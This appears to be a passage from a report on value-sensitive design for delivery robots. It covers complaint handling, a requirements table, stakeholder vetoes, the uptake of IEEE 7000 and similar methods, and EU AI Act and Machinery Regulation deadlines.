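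A delivery company should change its operations in response to complaints. Each robot could carry a phone number in large raised print and a button that connects to a person, so that nobody needs the company's app to complain. If a robot leaves someone stuck in the road, the company could withdraw its robots from that street the same day and keep them off it until it finds the cause. After three such cases in a month, it could suspend the whole service. The person who makes that decision shouldn't earn a bonus for deliveries, and the town should have the power to make it too.

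People who avoid the street won't complain, so someone from the company should walk or wheel the routes regularly, preferably with a person who used to take them.

By the end, the team should have a table like this one, with a named individual in place of each job title:

| Value | Requirement | Test | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the town | At least half of deliveries replace a car journey | Survey of customers after three months | Chief executive |
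| Freedom of movement | Never stop within 1.5 metres of a ramp, except in a breakdown | 300 passes without a stop, then staged breakdowns with wheelchair users | Head of navigation |
| Safety | Nobody's yearly risk of injury exceeds the company's share of the limit | Monthly estimate for the most exposed person on each route | Safety engineer |
| Privacy | Blur faces before storing any video | Outside inspector checks a random sample | Data protection officer |
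| Independence | Blind customers can order and collect without help | Blind testers place and collect 20 orders | App manager |
| Accountability | A person answers the complaint button within a minute | Unannounced calls at different times of day | Head of operations |

### What can still go wrong?

Asking people what they value doesn't settle their conflicts. Blind pedestrians may want the robot to make a steady noise, while residents want quiet at night. Ranking safety above quiet would justify almost any volume. The team could look for the quietest sound that blind testers reliably notice from three metres away, and stop deliveries at 10 p.m. Some people would still be unhappy, and someone would have to make the decision and sign it. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list arbitrating between conflicting values among the gaps in robotics that will take longest to fill.

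A more serious problem is that the people a company invites may have no power over what it does. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholder representatives help rank the values by importance to the organisation, but executives still control the budget. A company could consult the representatives and still build the robot it had already planned. One remedy, similar to what Baum and Slavkovik suggest, is to give representatives of disabled pedestrians a veto over changes to the ramp rule. The veto should cover only the prohibitions, because a veto over everything would let a few people block a useful service because they dislike robots. The company should also publish each request it rejects, with its reason.

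People can end up following any procedure without thinking. The researchers who tried the HRI Value Compass said its biggest drawback was that some questions were long and repetitive, and tired people give short answers. Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn that fairness is not "a single checklist" to complete at the start, because companies keep updating their robots. A company can check for this problem by counting how many designs the procedure has changed or stopped. If it has used the procedure on ten products and changed none of them, its staff are probably just filling in forms.

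The documents are a minor expense for a company that can afford a fleet of robots. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* costs £232, and IEEE (2021) offers its standard free of charge through its GET programme. Staff time and redesign cost more. After UNICEF used the IEEE method on its online platform Yoma, the platform's chief technology officer estimated that the method changed 80–85% of how one designs a system. He said he would "definitely use it again".

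### Do companies use these methods?

There seems to be no survey of how many robot companies use value sensitive design, IEEE 7000 or BS 8611. The published evidence is mostly individual cases, and neither the telemedicine company nor Yoma makes robots. The Danish drone was a prototype, and the engineers at Landuyt's company found the care-centred method too remote from their daily work.

Spiekermann and Winkler claim that their method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. Even if they are right, finding a harm is easier than persuading a company to pay for removing it. For the telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. A small company couldn't investigate 54 problems in equal depth, so the method's success depends on how many the company fixed.

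The trial of the HRI Value Compass suggests why people may admire a method without adopting it. Twenty researchers and students each used the tool on two imaginary robots, which took 70 minutes on average. They rated it 4.1 out of 5 for making them think about things they hadn't considered, but only 2.9 for whether they would use it in future studies. Another 26 people started the trial but didn't finish. The participants came through professional contacts, so they probably rated the tool higher than strangers would have.

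### What does EU law require?

Companies in the European Union have some duties whether or not they adopt a voluntary standard. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several deadlines and changed the rules for machines.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that, under the original Act, AI used as a safety component in a machine could fall under both the Act's high-risk rules and the EU's Machinery Regulation. A delivery robot's pedestrian-detection system might well have been an example. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for such AI will now go into the Machinery Regulation instead.

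The dates that matter most to a robot company are these:

| From | Duty |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Have a legal basis for recording identifiable passers-by, under the General Data Protection Regulation |
| 2 February 2025 | Observe the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
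| 20 January 2027 | Meet the Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | Meet the high-risk rules for stand-alone AI in areas such as biometrics and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Meet the high-risk rules for AI built into certain other regulated products |

The 2025 date comes from the law firm CMS, and the two high-risk dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. This duty will rarely matter for a box-shaped delivery robot, but it matters more for a robot that talks to customers in a human voice. The December 2027 rules could apply to a delivery company that used facial recognition or managed its remaining couriers with AI.

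The duties for AI safety systems in machines are the least settled. Ståhl and Romani (2026) point out in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. They imagine a forklift truck that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker, and that has no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

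These laws also don't require a delivery company to consult wheelchair users before its robots arrive. A town can make this consultation a condition of the permit.
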